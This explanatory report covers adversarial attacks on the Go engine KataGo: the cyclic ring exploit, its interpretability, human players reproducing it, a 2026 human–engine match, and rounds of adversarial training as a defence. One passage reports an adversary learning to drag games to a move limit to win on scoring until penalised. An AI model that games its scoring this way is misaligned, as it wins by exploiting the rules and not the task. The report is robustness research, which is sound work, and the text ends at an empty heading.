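To find where in the network the misjudgment arises, Wang and colleagues compared its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. Each main layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels. A channel is a 19 by 19 grid with one number for each point on the board, and it may respond to a particular pattern of stones.

The researchers took positions that contained a ring and broke it with as small a change as possible, either swapping the colour of one stone or of two neighbouring stones, or moving one stone by one space. Each change left the best move and the status of every group the same and moved the score by at most one point. A Go player would judge the two boards alike, but many KataGo networks evaluated them very differently.

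The main pair of boards came from a real game between a team member and KataGo, and they differ in the colour of a single stone. At layer 25, the network's activations on the two boards are fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differ strongly across the whole board, most clearly those the researchers label M4 and K15.

They then gave the board with the intact ring to the 2022 network and to a later KataGo network whose training had included ring positions. The same channels stood out at layer 26. Training on rings had changed the network's response in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

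A later network differs from an earlier one in many ways, so the researchers compared nine networks from the same run. Four were older than the 2022 network and four were newer, and only the newest two had trained on rings. Those two differed from the 2022 network much more than the other six did, which suggests that the ring positions, rather than ordinary training, caused the shift. The channels M4 and K15 also stood out in a pair of positions the researchers built by hand. They stood out less in a pair where the ring was safe, and not at all in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the swapped stone made no difference to it.

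These comparisons show that the network responds to the closed ring itself and where that response is easiest to see, but they do not show that the two channels at layer 26 cause the misjudgment. The networks with ring training diverged from the others gradually from about layer 11 and sharply from about layer 21, so the channels may just carry forward an error from earlier layers. The researchers also say that the channels may not be the root cause.

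Testing for a cause requires interfering with the network. Activation patching means recording activations on one input, inserting them while the network processes another, and checking whether the output changes. Ablation means switching a component off. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies both methods to a network that plays chess. For KataGo, the equivalent would be to record M4 and K15 on the board with the broken ring, insert them while the network evaluates the intact ring, and check whether its estimate moves towards the correct one. Wang and colleagues did not do this, though they proposed the channels as a place to try such interventions. They also examined only a few positions, and the comparison doesn't show what the network computes when it evaluates a ring.

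### Wu's explanation

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed an answer to that question, most fully in his early 2023 comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post that explains the attack to general readers.

The 2022 network is convolutional, so each layer computes a new value for each point from the three-by-three block around it. Information therefore travels one point per layer, apart from some board-wide averages that KataGo adds. Wu compares the process to a game of telephone. To judge whether a long chain of stones is safe, the network has to combine information from all along the chain in many small steps.

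Wu thinks the network does this by passing running totals of liberties from stone to stone. Suppose a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Other totals travel the opposite way. In a group that branches but has no loops, every total eventually reaches an end, and the sums are correct.

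A ring has no end, so the totals keep circulating and count the same liberties again, because a total doesn't record which liberties it already includes. In a ring of 16 stones with six liberties, for example, the total is six after one lap and 12 after two. The network has 40 blocks, enough for at least two laps, so a ring close to capture could look as safe as a group with twice as many liberties or more.

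Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a set of connected points without recording which ones it has visited. The code works on anything shaped like a tree but fails on a loop. Keeping that record takes extra memory, and Wu argues that training gave the network little pressure to learn to do it, because the simpler method works on more than 99.9 per cent of training positions. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

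In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go players' forum, Wu describes a similar rule that counts eyes as well as liberties. He is over 70 per cent confident that the general picture is right but says the details may be wrong.

The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. Wu found that in many positions the misjudgment goes away if he breaks the ring, even when the inner group stays surrounded. The misjudgment occurs whether most of the ring's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inner group. The blogger had doubted that Wu's account was complete, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

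Other engines make the same mistake. Wu set up test positions for ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, another independent copy of the AlphaZero design, and all three badly misjudged the rings. This helps explain how the adversary won a few games against ELF and Leela Zero without any retraining. But these engines are all convolutional and learned by self-play, so their shared failure doesn't show whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

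### Two-headed dragons and the shortage of examples

Go programmers had already met the problem in another form. Some empty points look like eyes but are not, because the surrounding stones belong to separate pieces. If the opponent threatens one piece, its owner has to fill the point to save it. Players call this a false eye and recognise it by looking at the neighbouring points, including the diagonals. Landman (1996) points out in *Eyespace Values in Go* that this local test can be wrong. If the pieces also connect elsewhere, forming a loop that contains the eye, the opponent cannot threaten them separately and the eye is real. A group can even live with two eyes that this test classes as false, and players call such a group a two-headed dragon.

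Wu says that AlphaZero-style engines were already known to often misjudge two-headed dragons, and he had tested ELF and Leela Zero on ring-shaped groups a couple of years before the attack. The adversary was the first program to learn to create such positions.

A rule that fails on rings could make a living group look dead as well as a dying one look safe. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, another players' thread, one poster noticed that KataGo sometimes started a complicated ko or played elsewhere when it could simply have killed one of the adversary's large rings. Another replied that a network that has not learned the concept should be expected to make errors in both directions.

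These shapes almost never come up in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large rings that are not safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Landman calls cases in which a loop turns a false eye into a real one "extremely rare, but not unknown". *False eyes and snakes*, a web page about such groups, shows five professional games from between 1967 and 2019 in which a group's life depended on such a loop.

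The failure may be due more to the rarity of rings in the training games than to convolution. Wu began starting a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and within two months the network's predictions in many such positions changed dramatically. A convolutional network can therefore learn to judge at least some rings once it trains on enough of them. The research team also trained networks with larger kernels, in which each layer covers a block bigger than three by three and information travels further per step, but the weakness did not improve. The scarcity of rings could also explain this result, because the team trained these networks on old KataGo games, which contained hardly any. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the team later built an engine on a transformer, which does not use convolution, and that it too lost to the cyclic attack.

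Another difficulty for the liberty-counting explanation is that KataGo's network doesn't have to work out every liberty count itself, because a hand-written routine supplies some of this information as input. Wu had earlier found that these inputs removed ordinary blind spots about groups running short of liberties. But Wu designed them to mark only stones with one, two or three liberties, so they would not help with a ring that has eight liberties and already needs attention. To judge such a ring, the network still has to combine the ring's liberties, its possible eyes and the strength of the groups around it.

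Wu's claim involves both convolution and scarce data, and the evidence for scarce data is stronger. The exact counting rule remains a hypothesis because nobody has found it in the network. The precise shape inside the ring seems to matter little, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows later variants with different inner shapes, all easy for a human to handle.

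### Errors that no attacker provoked

KataGo and its relatives also make mistakes when nobody is trying to exploit them. Wang and colleagues list several, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. One is misreading ladders. In a ladder, often the first tactic beginners learn, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one reasonable move at each step. The outcome depends on what lies at the far end, often dozens of moves away, and engines misjudge it even with thousands of playouts per move. Wu solved this for KataGo with a separate routine that reads ladders and gives the result to the network. He addressed mistakes in some very complicated openings by adding a large collection of variations to the training. Both repairs were possible because people already knew about the weaknesses.

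Comparing KataGo's moves with perfect play tests it more systematically. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) did this at the University of Alberta with endgame puzzles that a program can solve exactly. In these puzzles the players have already secured most of the board, and the remaining fights are small and independent, so the solver can analyse each one separately and then work out the best order of play. The 22 original problems come from a mathematical book on Go endgames. In each of them White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so one slightly inferior move can lose the game.

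The researchers also used a version of each problem with clearer boundaries between the fights. They made two larger sets, one by having the solver play out some of the problems move by move and the other from parts of a single problem. They compared a weak early network with a strong one, newer than the 2022 network, and counted how often KataGo chose a move that preserved the win. The figures are averages over five runs.

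| Test set | Positions | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With 100 visits, the strong network still got about a quarter of the original problems wrong. The two larger sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. Husna and Müller also had the strong network, with 500 visits, play against the solver from those positions. It kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games from the perfect-game set and in all games from the other.

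More search did not reliably help. As the researchers raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one of the modified problems, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one with more search. In one of the original problems, KataGo never chose the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further search went to a losing move. The researchers attributed many of the errors to long corridors, narrow strips of open points where several moves have nearly the same value. The network has not learned the exact order of these values and often ranks a simple capture above a move worth slightly more.

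These puzzles are unusually hard and are composed so that half a point decides the game. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often KataGo goes wrong in an ordinary endgame, where such a slip would rarely change the result. They do show that training by self-play can leave lasting errors in small, well-defined fights. The errors on cyclic groups are far more serious, because KataGo can lose a whole ring of stones and with it a game it was winning by a huge margin.

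## Games played by people

Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan player who annotated the cyclic adversary's games, learned to play its attack himself. According to *Human games*, a page on the research team's website, he studied the adversary's game records beforehand and played without help from a program. Unlike the adversary, he could not run KataGo's network to predict its replies.

### Pelrine's games

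Pelrine played most of his games on the public Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a bot that ran a customised version of KataGo and had no connection with the research team. The bot was ranked 9 dan and was then the strongest that people could challenge on the server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it under the server's normal conditions for human players. In the game he lost, he captured the bot's ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

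As that loss illustrates, the attacker gives up points elsewhere while surrounding the ring, so the captured ring has to be worth more than those points. Wang and colleagues point out that Pelrine therefore also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, which takes ordinary Go skill.

Pelrine also gave the bot three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. The stones made it harder for Pelrine to set up the inner group that the ring forms around, because they surrounded it from the start. By move 141 he had encircled the bot's ring, but the encirclement was full of defects. The bot could easily have saved the ring by making two eyes inside it or capturing some of the stones that held the encirclement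 together. It did neither, lost the ring and resigned at move 227. A competent human would have escaped, so Pelrine won mainly because the bot misjudged its ring.

Pelrine played Black in one of the even games. After move 189, the bot could no longer save its ring, although the ring still had several liberties. The bot played on until Pelrine captured the ring, then resigned at move 237.

Because JBXKata005 belonged to someone else, the team could not have picked a weak setting for it. But Wang and colleagues don't say how many visits it used per move, so its strength is uncertain. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each set to 100,000 visits per move. That is about 24 times the 4,096 visits at which the 2022 KataGo network is already far above human level. In the KataGo game, Pelrine faced a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. The team expected it to be at least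 as strong as the 2022 network.

Against KataGo, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the one gap in its ring around that group. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in that part of the board could escape.

He took more risk against Leela Zero. At move 95 he kept encircling instead of making a safe connection. He completed the encirclement by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the groups around it. It did not do so in time and resigned at move 199.

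Wang and colleagues show one game against each engine at this setting and don't say how many they attempted. These games prove that a person can win there, but not how often. At 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. With so few games, his true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. For the 14 wins in 15 games on KGS, the range is about 68 to almost 100 per cent.

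Even the low end of the range of people's win rates against Leela Zero is well above the 6 per cent that the original cyclic adversary achieved without further training. The comparison is loose because Leela Zero searched more deeply, and so played better, against the adversary. People can also change their plan after an unexpected reply, which the adversary was poorly equipped to do against an unfamiliar engine.

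One 6-dan player, who co-wrote the paper, won all these games. The team published them, so anyone can check that he won and how. But because he is a strong player, his wins are weak evidence of how much skill the attack requires.

### Press reports and other players

In *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* (2023), the South Korean reporter Choi Seung-woo dates the Financial Times story about Pelrine to 18 February 2023 and repeats its count of 14 wins in 15 games. The American Go Association archived the opening of the story, which places Pelrine "one level below the top amateur ranking", consistent with 6 dan. Choi instead ranks him second among American amateurs, which is probably a garbled version of the same phrase.

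The coverage was imprecise about what Pelrine had beaten and how. His 14 wins were against the KGS bot, but Choi and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* both call the opponent KataGo. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum thread, Jasiek complained that the news article left it unclear which program had lost. Pelrine got the strategy from a program but chose every move himself, although PC Gamer joked that people can beat the machine if they obey another machine's orders. The Financial Times called the flaw "previously unknown", but Wu wrote in Jasiek's thread that he had tested other engines for it in about 2020 or 2021.

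Pelrine may not have been the first to use the method. Another player in the thread said that a 5-kyu player had reported succeeding with it on the server OGS two months earlier, around December 2022. A 5-kyu player is ten ranks below Pelrine and would normally have no chance against a strong engine. If the report is accurate, ordinary club players can carry out the attack. But the report is second-hand, and the engine's settings are unknown.

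By the time Wang and colleagues published their paper in 2023, other people had independently reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo. They had also used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai, which are open-source, and against FineArt, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent and has not been released. The researchers point out the risk that a person can learn the attack on an engine anyone can download and then use it on one that nobody outside the company can inspect. They do not name the players or give numbers of games, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works for other people.

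People can copy this attack because it is simple. In an August 2026 interview with the games blogger Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said he believes KataGo misjudges many other kinds of position, but he sees no reason to expect people to understand them easily. He thinks the ring became famous because it was the easy one. If he is right, people's success with rings is a poor guide to whether they could exploit the next weakness that a program finds.

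KataGo had been training on ring positions since December 2022, but in February 2023 Wu wrote in Jasiek's thread that most of the improvement was in positions shortly before the capture. He thought that a player who made the capture inevitable earlier could probably still exploit KataGo. He expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions as the project trained more networks.

The weakness was still there more than a year later. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that a human expert could replicate the attacks that new adversaries had learned against KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, both trained on ring positions. The expert is presumably Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, so this result lacks the outside confirmation that the original attack has.

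### Novices against the adversaries

Tony Wang, the first author of the 2023 paper, is the novice who beat the programs that beat KataGo. He played the original cyclic adversary and the pass adversary once each with each colour, and won all four games. Each adversary searched 600 positions per move. *Human games* lists the margins.

| Opponent | Wang's colour | Wang's winning margin (points) | Moves |
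|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary | White | 65.5 | 194 |
| Original cyclic adversary | Black | 36.5 | 253 |
| Pass adversary | White | 314.5 | 428 |
| Pass adversary | Black | 253.5 | 473 |

The margins against the pass adversary are close to the largest possible. Wang's lead of 314.5 as White includes 6.5 points of compensation, so he was 308 points ahead on a board of 361 and must have held more than nine-tenths of it. Both games lasted longer than 361 moves, which suggests that he captured many stones and the players then refilled the empty points. The pass adversary ends up with almost no points against someone who captures its scattered stones instead of passing.

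The cyclic adversary was harder to beat, probably because it had learned to capture stones, which helps a little against any opponent, but Wang still won comfortably.

The test is slightly unfair to the adversaries, because their search predicts the opponent's moves with the 2022 KataGo network, and a novice plays very differently. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the human player would have produced many more wins, because the adversaries do poorly even against KataGo networks other than the ones they trained on. The team did not build such a model, so this is a conjecture. It is convincing for the pass adversary, which lost by more than 250 points. It is less certain for the cyclic adversary, which lost one game by only 36.5 points and could exploit some of a novice's mistakes if its search predicted them.

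The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary, running it on KGS for a month under the name Adversary0. It played more than 2,300 games there and earned its rank of around 17 kyu. These games are stronger evidence than one author's four games, and they refine the claim that novices beat the adversary. Someone who had just learned the rules would probably lose to it, but a player somewhat above 17 kyu, still a weak amateur, should usually win.

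Other bots on KGS also played Adversary0, and Wang and colleagues report that these games showed the same ring weakness. The adversary could therefore beat strong engines on the same server where it was losing to casual players, who are much weaker than KataGo.

### The 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in a televised match in Seoul. The Korea Baduk Association organised the match to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss to AlphaGo, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

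Shin played Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and White received only half a point of compensation. This gave him an extra move on top of the usual advantage of going first. Morse and the broadcasters put this at about 18.5 points. Morse values a stone at about 14 points, so by his estimate the nine stones that Pelrine gave the KGS bot were worth more than 100 points.

Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move, according to the Yangcheng Evening News article *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, it could reportedly search 26,000 variations in that time. If these are visits, that is about six times the 4,096-visit setting, but only about a quarter of the 100,000 visits used by the engines that Pelrine beat.

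| Date (2026) | Result | Moves | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | not reported |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | about 4 h 50 min |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | about 3 h 20 min |

(The Yangcheng Evening News gives 299 moves for the second game.)

In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly rose above 99 per cent, but a mistake in the lower right corner let KataGo take over. According to Morse, a strange early move by KataGo had unsettled Shin, who took it as a sign that the engine was playing to trick him and became too defensive. Later he felt he had to make up for this and started a fight in the centre, which he lost.

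Shin prepared differently for the second game. He steered KataGo into a 53-move joseki, a standard sequence of moves in a corner, which settled about a quarter of the board within five minutes and left less room for complications. Professionals had studied this sequence for years with engines, so he could play it from memory. With his 102nd move he split a large white group in the centre and won the fight that followed, although his estimated chance of winning dipped to 89 per cent at one point. In the third game he mostly avoided fighting and built territory, and the estimate never fell below 95 per cent, according to The Korea Times (2026).

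None of this resembles the cyclic attack. Morse, who had analysed the second and third games in public commentaries, told Lantz that the exploit was "not at all part" of Shin's wins, and the press reports do not mention a captured ring. The scores also suggest that Shin did not use the exploit. A player who uses the cyclic attack falls far behind and then gains many points at once. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 4.5 and 11.5 ahead, so KataGo outplayed him by about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

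Shin prepared specifically for KataGo, studying it for months. But the long joseki is sound play against anyone, whereas Pelrine's strategy would lose badly to a strong human. Morse thinks Shin could have tried the cyclic attack but that it would have been "lame". He also says the attack would no longer work because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to misjudge. He cites no games to support this, and the May 2024 network was still vulnerable after the same kind of training.

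The match does not show exactly how large the gap is between the best human and the best engine, partly because of KataGo's settings. The engine has a handicap mode, which it learned from games between a copy with a large search budget and a copy with a small one. In this mode it chooses complicated moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Morse believes that the organisers had switched the mode off. He thinks the mode might have won KataGo the second game, though he admits that the engine's strange move in the first game is hard to explain if the mode was off. Shin said after the match that the engine seemed "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when it was behind, which fits Morse's account. The sponsors plan to make the match annual and to use stronger settings next time.

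The time limits also favoured Shin. In the third game KataGo made about 110 moves in at most 37 minutes, and Shin had most of the remaining two and three-quarter hours. Professionals do much worse in casual two-stone games against FineArt, where each side has a minute per move. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 per cent of these games.

Three games are also too few to estimate Shin's win rate precisely, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 99 per cent. Shin had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Before the match he said that it was "currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game". After winning, he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with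 two stones.

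## Defence experiments: training KataGo on known attacks

KataGo began training on positions from the cyclic attack in December 2022, soon after the research team found it. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and three colleagues tested how well such training works in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Four of the five had worked on the original attack. The group attacked networks from KataGo's official training, and also ran their own training programme in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve.

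### Three tests of robustness

An engine is robust if it plays well both on average and in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues defined three ways to test this.

An engine is human-robust if no player of ordinary skill would consistently and intentionally turn its losses into wins by taking over some of its moves. In this test, an observer who knows everything about the game chooses which decisions to hand to the player. If the player chose, they would have to foresee the engine's blunder or choose afterwards with hindsight. The player must succeed consistently, to exclude lucky guesses, and intentionally, to exclude good moves played for bad reasons. For instance, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but sometimes spoils an adversary's plan, and they stop doing it as they improve.

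The test always refers to a stated set of opponents. Without that limit no engine could pass, because one can invent an opponent that resigns whenever a human steps in. Tseng and colleagues used the opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and gray-box access, and every engine they tested failed. Against the cyclic attacks, a person could capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the ring falls, since those stones have few liberties and no way to gain more. The researchers write that a human amateur would get such decisions right "virtually 100% of the time", a judgement they based on how simple the moves are and did not test with players.

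Training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to train an attacker that beats the engine at a chosen rate, without using more computing per move than the engine does. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so experiments only give upper limits. If an attack succeeds after 2,000 days of computing, then 2,000 days are enough, but if one fails, a better method might still succeed. For a win rate of 50 per cent, the minimum can never exceed the computing used to train the engine, because a second engine of the same quality would win half the games. Tseng and colleagues therefore express each attacker's training computing as a share of the engine's.

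They also revised the estimate of what KataGo's training had cost, to allow for the volunteers' deeper searches. The new estimate is

cost in V100 days = 6,730 + 7.165 × (1.25 · A + 1.75 · B)

where 6,730 is the cost of the run on which the old estimate also rested, 7.165 is what a million rows of training data cost in its last phase, and A and B are the millions of rows that volunteers added before and after March 2023, when the project deepened its searches. The 2022 network had about 1,669 million rows from volunteers, all from before that date, so the formula gives 21,681 days, up from 15,881. On this estimate the original cyclic adversary used 10 per cent of its victim's computing, not 14.

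Inference-compute robustness is how quickly an engine's win rate against an adversary rises as the engine searches more. An engine that is robust in this sense can correct its mistakes by searching more.

The attack method was largely the same as before, but no adversary started from random weights. Some started from the original cyclic adversary or its descendants. Others started from an early checkpoint, a copy saved 164 V100 days into the original run, when the adversary could beat the 2022 network without search but had not yet learned to use rings. The researchers hoped this start would lead to different attacks. The compute figures below include the training of an adversary's ancestors.

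### Ring positions in KataGo's own training

David Wu defended KataGo with a form of adversarial training that does not need an adversary. He started 0.08 per cent of the self-play games from positions he had written by hand, based on the original cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides to the end, so its value head learned from the results which side was actually winning. Online Go players found other ring positions, which Wu added, and the share of games started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

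This method needs little extra computing because most of the training is unchanged. But someone has to recognise the weakness and compose examples of it, so the network learns only about shapes that people have thought of. The method was also slow at first, taking several hundred million training steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate.

By May 2023, the original adversary's win rate against KataGo had fallen. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, it won only 118 of 2,000 games against that month's KataGo network, even though the network played without search. In another test, the adversary lost all 50 games.

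The researchers then resumed training the adversary from its existing weights, this time against the May 2023 network. After 1,155 more V100 days, it won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) against that network playing with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner. Including the original training, the adversary had used 3,378 V100 days, or 13 per cent of the victim's total.

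The attack's 47 per cent win rate is much lower than the original 97 per cent, but no human could expect to match it against that setting in ordinary play. Moving the ring was enough to undo most of five months of defensive training, which suggests that the network had learned to handle particular ring positions but not a general rule about rings.

KataGo continued to train on rings, and by December 2023 it had received 3.3 times as much of this training as by May, measured by training data generated. The strongest network at the end of 2023 had 18 blocks of a new design. It was superhuman with only 64 visits, at an estimated rating of 3,951, compared with a human record of 3,877. Tseng and colleagues trained two successful adversaries against it.

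### The gift attack

One of the two, the gift adversary, started from the early checkpoint and found a weakness unrelated to rings. It beat the December 2023 network with 512 visits in 91 per cent of games.

Its attack relies on an exchange that Go players call sending two, receiving one. In its simplest form, the exchange takes place on three points in a row, next to a black group that has only one eye and is therefore dead. White, the victim, has a stone on the middle point, and the other two are empty.

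1. White adds a stone on one of the outer points. The two white stones now have a single liberty, the other outer point.
2. Black plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. White would normally play on the middle point again and capture the single black stone. But this would restore the exact board from before step 1, which the superko rule forbids.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black uses the next turn to close the gap and make a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

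White could still recapture after making a threat that Black had to answer, so the adversary needs positions in which White has no good threats. It also needs a large dead group, so that reviving it changes who wins.

White gains nothing from step 1. Even without the superko rule, White would lose two stones, take one back and end up with the same board. KataGo still offered the stones, although it had trained under superko rules and its network receives an input that marks forbidden recaptures when they come up in the search.

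One of the games in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, shows how long the attack takes to prepare. The victim, playing White with 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. For more than a hundred moves the game looked normal, apart from the adversary's poor play. At moves 117 and 127 the adversary placed stones inside White's territory that White could have captured with correct play. From move 206 White repeatedly offered two stones, at first without harm. After Black made an eye at the top of the board at move 263, another such offer would revive Black's whole group. White made it at move 344. Black captured the stones, White could not recapture, and Black made the second eye at move 347. White still appeared to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366, and Black won by 10.5 points.

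The adversary won nine of the ten sample games on that page, by 10.5 to 105.5 points. Most of these margins are smaller than those in the cyclic attack.

The adversary first learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that the adversary would win from positions it would lose if play continued. They began to count games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, and the share of such games dropped from 59 to 22 per cent. They then penalised them more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the share dropped to zero.

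The attack took about 1,860 V100 GPU days, or 6 per cent of the compute used to train the victim, but it works only in narrow conditions. It loses most of its effectiveness once the victim searches well beyond 1,000 positions, and it won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network had just 4 visits. After the researchers disclosed the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift adversary's games. The weakness had probably existed for years, but the adversary learned to reach positions that exposed it only against the one network it trained on.

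### New cyclic attacks on later networks

The other adversary, which the researchers call continuous, started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. It trained for another 1,098 V100 days against a series of KataGo networks from August to December 2023, switching to a newer one every few weeks. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits and 65 per cent with 4,096. Its training took 4,476 V100 days in total, or 13 per cent of the compute used to train the victim.

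The continuous adversary also captures rings, but it builds almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary varied its shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training stopped many versions of the attack from working, so the adversary settled on one of the few that still did. In one game against the network with 65,536 visits, the adversary marked out a large group in the centre by move 65, and the victim had loosely surrounded it by move 98. The victim could have saved its ring as late as move 210, but it played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring seven moves later.

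In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training, and this defence worked faster than the earlier one. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits.

The researchers further fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. After 293 V100 days, the resulting "big adversary" won 75 per cent of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, although it had trained only against victims with up to 1,024 visits. The researchers stopped the run while it was still improving because each further doubling of the victim's search greatly increased the compute needed for training games. The big adversary's rings are larger than earlier ones and oblong. Its training took 3,671 V100 days in total, or 9 per cent of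 the compute used to train the victim.

The big adversary needed about a quarter of the extra training that the continuous adversary did, although its victim had trained on more ring positions. When the December 2023 network searched deeply, the big adversary also beat it more often than the continuous adversary did. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary was slow because its curriculum was long and it happened to find a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. If so, the amount of training an attack needs depends a good deal on luck, and the extra 1,098 days are weak evidence of how robust the December network was.

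KataGo trained on about 1.26 billion new rows of data between the last network without ring training and the May 2024 network. If games that started from rings contributed in proportion to their number, they supplied between one and four million of those rows. According to the researchers, a person who has seen a handful of such games can defend against all the variants, but the network still lost to a larger ring.

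The May 2024 network was not the strongest KataGo of its time. The project had just begun to release larger 28-block networks, which Tseng and colleagues left out because running them would have required adapting their modified copy of KataGo. There seems to be no published test of these attacks on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether two more years of training on ring positions, larger networks and the change of architecture have removed the weakness.

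### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence responded to attacks after people had found them. Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks, using a method they call iterated adversarial training. The defender began as the 2022 KataGo network and the attacker as the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained until its results against the current attacker stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new defender.

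Unlike Wu's method, this one has the defender play whole games against the attacker, so nobody has to compose positions or even understand the attack. It also devotes a much larger share of training to the attack. In each round, 18 per cent of the defender's games were against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. The defender learned only from its own moves in games against the attacker but from both sides' moves in self-play, so about 90 per cent of its data for the policy head came from self-play. The researchers chose this mixture after trial runs. With 80 per cent or less from self-play, the engine often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 95 per cent or more, it learned to resist the attack more slowly.

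Each defender soon beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, partly because its training data still included games from those rounds. But the defenders remained easy to beat when they used only 4 visits, and they rarely reached a 100 per cent win rate even though the attackers play weak and repetitive Go.

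Training the defenders took between 8 and 85 V100 days per round and 282 in total, while training the attackers took 5,114. The fourth attacker took 1,195, partly because the researchers trained it for about 420 V100 days against a half-trained version of the defender, a step they later decided was unnecessary. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers made slow progress and did poorly against defenders with 16 visits or more.

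The ninth attacker beat all nine defenders, even at 4,096 visits, so the defenders in those rounds had probably not become robust. The earlier attackers had probably settled on a mediocre strategy and spent their training refining it.

All nine attackers capture rings, but they set up the capture in different ways. The first builds a small living group inside the ring, and the second a very large one. The fourth to sixth mark out territory and let the defender invade it, so that the defender itself cuts off the inner group. The seventh and eighth put one or more kos inside the ring. The ninth makes a small diamond of four stones. In a game against the last defender with 65,536 visits, it completed the diamond at move 39. The defender's ring had closed around the diamond by move 80, and the attacker finished surrounding the ring at move 193, when the ring was already lost. The defenders had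 to learn each variation separately, although a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

After nine rounds, the last defender still lost 59 per cent of its games to the ninth attacker at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training the ninth attacker and all its predecessors took 7,337 V100 GPU days, or 26 per cent of the defender's total. The defender's total also includes the attackers from earlier rounds, because it needed them for its training.

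The last defender had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, though it remained far above human level. The 2022 network won 66 per cent of their games at 4,096 visits, which fits the researchers' estimate that the defender had lost about 107 rating points. The results form a circle. The 2022 network usually beats the last defender, which reliably beats the original cyclic adversary, and that adversary beats the 2022 network in 97 per cent of games.

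### Attackers from outside the nine rounds

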